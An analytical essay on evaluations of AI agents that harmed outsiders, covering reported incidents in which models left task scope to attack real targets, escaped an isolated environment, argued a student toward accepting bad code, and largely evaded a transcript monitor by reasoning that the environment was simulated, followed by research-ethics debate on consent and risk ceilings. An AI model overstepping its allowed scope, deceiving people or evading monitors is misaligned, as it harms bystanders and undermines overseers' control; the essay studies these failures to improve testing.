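The natural solution is for permission to lapse whenever the model changes. Reviews at fixed intervals would be too slow, and they would rest on the assumption that risk grows steadily, which Anthropic's later experiments contradict. In simulated exercises designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The older Opus 4.8 did so in 39%, Sonnet 5 in 12%, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about a third. The exact rates depend heavily on the setup, but the spread suggests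 that a tester can't infer how one model will behave from another's record.

A tester needs to know what a new model can do before deciding how much access is safe, but the test is meant to find that out. Testing in stages largely avoids this problem. The tester first runs each new model on a closed network, reads what it tried to do, and only then considers opening the connection. This takes longer and makes the early runs somewhat less realistic, but it would have been worthwhile for a model that misbehaved in about one run in five.

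The judgement may also have been wrong from the start, rather than becoming outdated. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which preceded Mythos 5, and nobody noticed it for months. AISI might have similar cases in its archives. The Record reports that the institute has begun scanning about 40,000 past evaluation samples for comparable behaviour. If it finds any, that would mean incidents with earlier models were unknown because nobody had looked for them.

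### What the testers have promised

Both organisations changed their procedures within weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every partner that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and says that Anthropic follows them too:

1. Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
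2. The instructions state which targets and actions are in scope, as orders and not as descriptions of the environment.
3. A monitor watches each run live, and if the model leaves the permitted scope, it alerts a person and ends the exercise.
4. The tester confirms beforehand that the task can be solved, because models facing an impossible task tend to look for targets elsewhere.

AISI has similarly committed to require staff to justify internet access, build monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and limit in advance how far a misbehaving agent could get.

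In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of the limits of its task just before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a statement of those limits at the start may have little effect by the end.

Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but an existing monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

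Closing the connection therefore matters most, because it protects outsiders regardless of what the model believes or how well it argues. It can still fail, since OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment. Anthropic and AISI also both allow exceptions. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need the internet, and will decide with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. AISI requires a justification for access but doesn't say who must accept it. In both cases, the people who want the test's results seem to decide whether to expose outsiders to it.

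### METR's reviews

Anthropic and AISI each promised an independent review by METR. Anthropic's agreement, announced on September 9, gives METR access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended. AISI and METR were still working out the scope of their review in August. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents.

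Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the OpenAI case, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that hundreds of agents had taken part, whereas the earlier impression was that there had been one or two. According to METR (2026), OpenAI twice invited them back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

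The investigators studied the agents rather than how the victim was treated. METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a copy of the report's introduction on an Argentine university's website, states that OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. METR took no payment for the work. According to The Decoder, METR proposes more broadly that AI companies systematically log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, chiefly to learn what drove the agents. This should help prevent further incidents, but it wouldn't establish whether OpenAI had informed Hugging Face promptly or owed it anything.

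Two other METR documents from the autumn could be mistaken for the missing findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it redacted nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers a different subject, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know that evidence is missing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its systems in October, so later reviews may rest on better evidence.

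All this access depends on the tested company's agreement. After Elaine Herzberg's death, the NTSB did not need Uber's permission to investigate, and it published findings about Uber's management as well as its software. No public body has a comparable role for AI tests.

### Notice, compensation and complaints

The new commitments are mostly about preventing the next incident. They say little about what a tester owes to outsiders if prevention fails.

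Neither Anthropic nor AISI has committed to a deadline for notifying affected people. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, but that period starts when the organisation learns of the breach, and two of Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed anything. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents doesn't cover most tests of general-purpose models. A deadline that started when the tester discovered the incident wouldn't have helped much either, since Anthropic sent its July notices three days after identifying the incidents. Outsiders also need testers to have a deadline for reviewing the records of their tests. If a tester had to check every run within a week and send notices within three days, nobody would wait more than ten days to hear about an incident that the check caught, whereas the person whose information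 Opus 4.6 read in January waited more than half a year.

The commitments don't mention compensation either. An organisation that learns of an intrusion has to investigate it, replace passwords and perhaps inform its customers. Anthropic said in July that it was working with the two organisations it had reached to repair the damage, and approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good attitude, but it isn't an offer to pay. An organisation that sued might have to show whether Anthropic or Irregular was at fault, using records that only those two companies hold. Demir's loss was too small for a lawsuit. Software companies often pay outsiders who report security flaws, and AISI could reasonably pay Demir on the same basis, since he found a serious fault in its test.

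Criminal law may not cover such cases. The main British offence of unauthorised access to a computer requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. This is hard to prove if an agent chose the target while its operators weren't watching. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police and whether any of those affected were considering legal action, but got no immediate answer.

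It is also unclear where someone like Demir could complain. He could write to AISI, but that is the organisation he would be complaining about. A data protection authority can investigate stolen chat histories, but probably not an attempt to trick a volunteer into accepting bad code. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, includes his case in its public list of AI incidents as *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), but it doesn't take complaints through that list. The entry's AI-generated summary also contains an error, naming AISI as the AI's developer when AISI was testing Anthropic's model.

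Even a good complaints body would help only people who know that something has happened to them. Demir knew that somebody was attacking a project, but not who. The two companies that Anthropic reached in July knew nothing. To protect organisations like these, the body would need the power to inspect testers' records without waiting for a complaint.

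## When people may be exposed without their consent

Sinan Can Demir spent time arguing with AISI's agent and Elaine Herzberg shared a road with Uber's experimental software, but neither had agreed to do so. Whether the testers wronged them by not asking depends on when anyone may put other people at risk without their consent. *Does benefit justify research with children?* points out that ethical theories deal mainly with harming people and little with imposing a risk of harm.

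Risk needs separate treatment from harm because most risks never result in harm. Suppose a firm tests a heavy robot with faulty brakes on a crowded pavement and, by luck, it hits nobody. If only causing harm is wrong, the firm did nothing wrong, which seems too lenient. But treating every risk of harm as wrong seems too strict, because nobody could then drive to work.

The literature offers four main ways to draw a line between these extremes: requiring consent from everyone at risk, waiving consent if the risk is low enough, letting a community decide on behalf of its members, or requiring testers to give people something in return for the risk.

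### Consent from everyone at risk

A study volunteer may refuse even a trivial risk, but US research rules give bystanders no right to refuse a serious one. Steel credits Holly Fernandez Lynch with observing that this difference is hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of volunteers and bystanders. The obvious remedy is to give bystanders the same right. Steel quotes Macer, who wants researchers to get consent from anyone a release of genetically modified insects might affect, even if no guideline requires it.

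The main objection to requiring every bystander's consent is that one refusal could stop any test in public. Almost every clinical trial affects outsiders, even if it only makes parking near the study site harder. All of these outsiders would have to agree, and any of them could later change their mind and halt the trial. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, adds that each person would have a veto no matter how much everyone else stood to gain.

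So far this shows only that the rule would be very burdensome. Steel also argues that a general right to refuse risks is impossible. If he drives, he slightly endangers the pedestrians he passes. If he stays in his apartment, he very slightly increases the chance that the floor will collapse onto his downstairs neighbour. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrians and the neighbour can't both have a right to refuse the risk he puts them under.

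A defender of universal consent can reply that testers are rarely in this position, because a firm can usually cancel a trial without endangering anybody. This reply works well against tests with little at stake, since nobody would have died if AI Village's agents had not sent their thank-you emails. But cancelling or delaying a trial is sometimes dangerous. In *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, Eyal uses the phrase "invisible graveyard" for the people who die while ethics reviews delay a treatment. Waymo's record suggests that delaying driverless cars could also lead to deaths.

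Van de Poel also objects that the information people need for consent may not exist yet. For example, nobody can tell a warehouse worker how often a new humanoid robot will fall over. She can still agree to work near it, provided the company admits that it doesn't know. Testers who don't know the risks therefore still have to ask for consent, and they have reason to tell people more.

Not every public test can require consent from everyone it exposes. But none of these objections excuses a tester who exposes a few people without asking for their consent when asking would be easy, as with the staff of a shop on a robot's route.

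### A ceiling on the risk

One advantage of a ceiling on risk is that testers can respect it without knowing who will pass by. The Common Rule's idea of minimal risk, SACHRP's threshold for reviewing risks to bystanders and the American injury limits for drones are all roughly ceilings of this kind. The best argument for a ceiling is that people constantly impose small risks on one another and are better off for being free to do so. For example, people accept a tiny risk from other people's cars and are free to drive themselves.

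Some philosophers go further and argue that testers need consent from bystanders less often than from research subjects, even when the risk is the same. Researchers use subjects as a means of getting data, but they don't use bystanders, since the study would go just as well without them. Kantian ethicists generally condemn a harm less if it is a side effect than if it is a means to an end. Eyal considers this a flaw in their view, because it gives them a reason to play down risks to bystanders. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on everyone's well-being, have no such reason.

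The Zurich researchers used the forum members, whose opinions they tried to change, whereas Uber's test didn't need Herzberg to be on the road. The forum members may therefore have had a stronger claim to be asked for their consent. But this can't justify exposing Herzberg to greater danger, because being hit by a car is just as deadly when it is a side effect of a test. If anything, the limit on acceptable risk should be lower for people who have no chance to refuse.

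The maximum acceptable risk is harder to set. Ethicists often compare a study's risks with those of other accepted activities, such as donating a kidney or fighting fires. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* objects that this comparison doesn't explain why the risks of those activities are permissible. It also fits bystanders poorly, because donors and firefighters volunteered. Ordinary traffic is a closer comparison, but people tolerate its dangers partly because it is so useful, so a robot that does much less good should have to meet a lower limit.

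### Why a ceiling per encounter fails at scale

Suppose each encounter with a robot carries a 1 in 10 million chance of serious injury. The expected number of injuries is the number of encounters, n, multiplied by the risk of each, p. If the encounters are independent, the chance that at least one person is injured is approximately:

P = 1 − e^(−np)

| Encounters | Expected serious injuries | Chance of at least one |
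|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (a small pilot) | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million (one day of a large service) | 0.1 | 10% |
| 7 million (one week) | 0.7 | 50% |
| 365 million (one year) | About 36 | Almost certain |

The small pilot will almost certainly hurt nobody, while the large service will seriously injure about 36 people a year. A ceiling on the risk per encounter treats them alike. It also doesn't limit each person's total risk, which grows with the number of encounters. Someone who passes two robots a day has 730 encounters a year and about a 1 in 14,000 chance of serious injury over that year.

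Eyal distinguishes the risk to each participant in a study from the chance that the study injures somebody, and argues that both matter. Suppose one trial deliberately infects 100 volunteers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury, and a conventional field trial enrolls 30,000 people who each face half that risk. The first is more dangerous for each participant, but its expected number of serious injuries is 0.01, compared with 1.5 for the second. He thinks critics of deliberate-infection trials for COVID vaccines mostly worried that somebody would be injured, and that many overlooked that this was probably less likely in a much smaller trial.

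An operator could reply that benefits grow with scale too. If 36,500 times as many encounters cause 36,500 times as many injuries, they also deliver 36,500 times as many parcels, so the balance stays the same. This is a reasonable defence of a finished service. It is weaker for a test, because knowledge usually grows more slowly than the number of encounters. When a tester estimates how often pedestrians have to step aside, for example, a hundred times as many encounters make the estimate only ten times as precise, while the expected injuries rise a hundredfold. (Rare faults are an exception, since a tester may need millions of encounters to see one at all.)

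A tester could therefore also limit the total expected injuries to B, which allows at most B/p encounters if each carries a risk p of injury. With a limit of 0.01 and a risk of 1 in 10 million, that is 100,000 encounters. For a million encounters, the tester would first have to reduce the risk to 1 in 100 million.

A small pilot can't show that the risk is this low, because a tester would need about 30 million encounters without a serious injury to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10 million per encounter. Most of the evidence has to come from other sources, such as impact tests with dummies or measurements of stopping distance on a closed site, and without it any ceiling on the risk is a guess.

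### Permission from the community

Giving each pedestrian a veto over passing cars makes little sense, but a community can sensibly decide how people may drive. Some ethicists therefore want researchers to ask the community for permission. Steel quotes Neuhaus, who argues that communities should decide on field trials of genetically modified animals because those trials affect their backyards, pets and playgrounds.

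He agrees that communities have this right but thinks they already exercise it through democratic government, so researchers who obey the law of a legitimate state have the community's permission. Further consultation can improve that permission but usually isn't necessary. In the US, researchers who test emergency treatments on patients unable to consent must consult the community first. The FDA expects them to consider what people say but not necessarily to follow it.

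On this view, Uber had Arizona's permission for its road tests because it complied with the governor's order. Even if it did, Uber still took risks it could easily have avoided, so permission does little to show that a test is acceptable. The argument is also weaker for new kinds of tests. Legislators have debated medical research for decades, but few have considered whether an experimental agent may email strangers. If a law doesn't mention an activity because nobody thought of it, the community hasn't decided to allow it.

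Van de Poel asks for more than legal compliance. He adapted the main requirements of the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration (the world's main code for medical researchers) and the Common Rule into 16 conditions for technologies whose effects nobody can fully predict. Two of these conditions together replace individual consent by requiring that testers inform the people they expose and that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment.

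He recognises that a majority might sacrifice a few people for its own convenience, and his other conditions are meant to prevent this. People must be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. Vulnerable people should be left out, receive extra protection or benefit particularly from the technology. The hazards and benefits must be distributed fairly, and irreversible harm must be compensated. He regards these conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist.

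Most of these conditions could work on a pavement, but a right to withdraw is difficult to provide there. If a wheelchair user can withdraw only by staying at home, the right gives her very little protection. If her withdrawal obliges the firm to remove its robots, she has the individual veto that collective approval was meant to avoid. A firm could sometimes compromise, for example by keeping its robots off the streets she uses most, but that would be impractical for thousands of people.

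The main difficulty with collective permission is that a majority may approve a trial whose burdens fall mainly on a minority. Most voters in a city can step around a robot, for example, but some people can't. Steel replies that nearly every law affects marginalised groups. If unequal political power invalidated a state's permission for research, he argues, it would also invalidate its decisions on taxes, traffic and clean air, and no real government would have any authority. He also doubts that the most affected group should decide alone. For example, a French trial of an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections enrolled gay men, but any resulting antibiotic resistance could affect everyone who is sexually active.

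This is a good argument against giving one group sole control over a test, but it doesn't show that a majority's approval makes the burdens fair. He accepts that weak representation is a good reason for a state to require direct consultation. For example, a city council that authorises a robot trial can still owe wheelchair users clear kerb ramps.

Some risks also cross borders. Sparrow, in *Xenotransplantation, Consent and International Justice*, discusses transplanting animal organs into people, which might allow an animal virus to adapt to humans and cause a pandemic. He argues that everyone whose life is at risk has a right to take part in the decision, not merely to be consulted. One country's citizens can't authorise a risk to another's, and no existing international body has the democratic credentials to decide for everybody.

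Security tests on the open internet have the same problem, though much less is at stake. Britain's elected government could authorise AISI's tests on behalf of people in Britain, but not on behalf of a student in Texas. Forum moderators are usually unelected, and email inboxes have no moderators.

When no legitimate government can speak for a community, Steel compares the community to an unconscious patient whose relatives can't be found. Doctors treat such a patient without consent if waiting would be harmful and hardly anyone would object. Similarly, researchers might test cooling roof coatings without consent. By this standard an agent could probably read public web pages, but the Reddit experiment would fail. The forum's rules already banned undisclosed AI comments, so researchers didn't need to guess what the community wanted.

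### Something in return

Companies that test on public roads keep most of the knowledge they gain, while everyone near the cars shares the risk. In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue that the companies should share their test data. They see this partly as compensation and partly as an imperfect substitute for consent, because a public authority can't make an informed decision for its residents without knowing how the tests are going.

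Under their proposal, companies would share more data as events became more serious:

1. During ordinary driving, they would share enough to show how the car behaves around other people, along with information useful to the city, such as pedestrian counts.
2. When a safety operator had to take over, they would share enough for other companies to recreate the situation and test their own software on it.
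3. After a collision, they would share as much as possible, so that others could establish the cause.

Data on takeovers and collisions would be available within one to two weeks. An independent organisation would manage it, much as the nonprofit MITRE does for aviation safety in the US. The proposal is attractive because sharing data also reduces the risk. If one company learns that its car misreads a certain junction, others can learn about the problem without exposing pedestrians to it again.

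Voluntary disclosure probably wouldn't achieve this. Singapore required test cars to carry a data recorder that used a government-approved format, whereas Sweden gave companies up to a year to report an incident and let them decide which data were relevant. Goedicke and colleagues found many of Waymo's descriptions of takeovers in California too vague to analyse, and concluded that companies won't volunteer data that no rule specifically requires.

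The companies' strongest legal objection is that the data are their property. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, which the government may not take for public use without compensation. Goedicke and colleagues answer that the companies could still use their data, would not have to reveal their algorithms, and work in an industry where they should expect safety rules. A court might also object to making disclosure a condition of a permit, as one did when Massachusetts required cigarette makers to disclose their ingredients. They reply that the test data concern the very danger the permit allows.

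Their answer on privacy is less complete. They say sharing can focus on failures and near misses, so passengers' journeys can stay private. But their proposal also includes data from ordinary driving, which could reveal who walks where. They suggest sharing totals instead of images in some cases, and sharing only totals should probably be the rule for all routine data.

Giving the public something in return may not help the person who gets hurt. Herzberg could not have benefited from a shared record of the crash that killed her, although the next pedestrian might have. Compensating the victim or her family is therefore a separate obligation. Such a return also cannot justify a reckless test, because a rich company could then buy the right to endanger people.

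Offers made beforehand can also exploit people. Sparrow criticises Martine Rothblatt's proposal to fund basic health care for a billion poor people with a $13,000 tax on each animal organ transplant. Poor countries might well accept the risk of a pandemic in exchange, but he argues that their agreement would carry little moral weight because wealthy countries already owe them basic health care. On a smaller scale, a city might offer to repair a neighbourhood's broken kerb ramps if residents accept delivery robots, even though it should repair the ramps anyway.

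### What more capable agents change

Each of these four answers becomes harder to apply as agents become more capable. Consent becomes less reliable because the agent may influence the person deciding. AISI's agent argued well enough to make Demir doubt a correct judgement. If an agent like that asked a stranger for permission to continue, it would be hard to know whether a yes reflected the stranger's wishes or the agent's skill at persuasion. A human should therefore ask for consent before the agent makes contact, and the agent should not write the request.

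A ceiling on risk protects people less well because the number of people exposed and the chance of harming each one can rise together. If a new model contacts ten times as many people and is ten times as likely to harm each of them, the expected harm rises a hundredfold. The calculation also assumes that encounters are independent, but copies of the same software can fail together, as when several Coco robots blocked a pavement in Chicago. Suppose that each day a fleet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a faulty update that injures 1,000 people. The expected number of injuries is still 0.1 a day, or about 36 a year, as in the large robot service. But the injuries would come in a disaster about once every 27 years rather than in a steady series of accidents, so a long safe record would be little evidence of how dangerous the fleet was.

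As a system becomes more capable, a community's approval can also remain in force after the facts behind it have changed, as happened with AISI's judgement about open internet access. A city council or parliament would probably take even longer than AISI to notice that the system it had approved could now do much more.

Sharing data in return is harder when the data are dangerous. Eyal mentions studies that endanger the public by providing recipes for biological attacks. Similarly, people could use the log of an agent that broke into a company to learn how to do the same. Detailed public records make sense for a car crash, but after a security test the tester may have to share the full log only with the victim and a trusted investigator, and publish a summary.

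### Permission in steps

Regulators can easily change a new technology early on, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, so many people depend on it that changing it is hard. Van de Poel, who takes this problem from the writer David Collingridge, proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and keeping the ability to stop. His conditions require testers to use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first, and then to scale up deliberately so that early mistakes stay small.

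California's staged permits for driverless cars work partly like this, and medical researchers do something similar when they try a treatment on a limited group. Eyal points out that this limits how many people can be injured but doesn't make the treatment safer for each participant.

For software agents, each step of permission has to depend on the agent's capability as well as the number of people it contacts, because capability can change overnight while that number stays the same. Suppose a tester has a limit of 0.01 expected serious injuries and good evidence that the risk per contact is 1 in 10 million. The tester may then make 100,000 contacts. If a new model might be ten times as dangerous, the same limit allows only 10,000 contacts until there is better evidence.

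Nobody can yet calculate an agent's risk to strangers this precisely, but runs on a closed network can give a rough estimate. A few dozen runs would probably have revealed a fault as common as the one AISI found in Mythos 5, though a model may behave differently with real people.

Stepwise permission also delays any good the technology could do. The delay matters most for a technology that may prevent deaths, such as a driverless car, and much less for an agent that writes thank-you notes. Testers can reduce the delay by moving quickly through the stages that involve no bystanders. They also have to be willing to return to an earlier stage, which becomes harder once customers rely on the service and the company has hired staff to run it.
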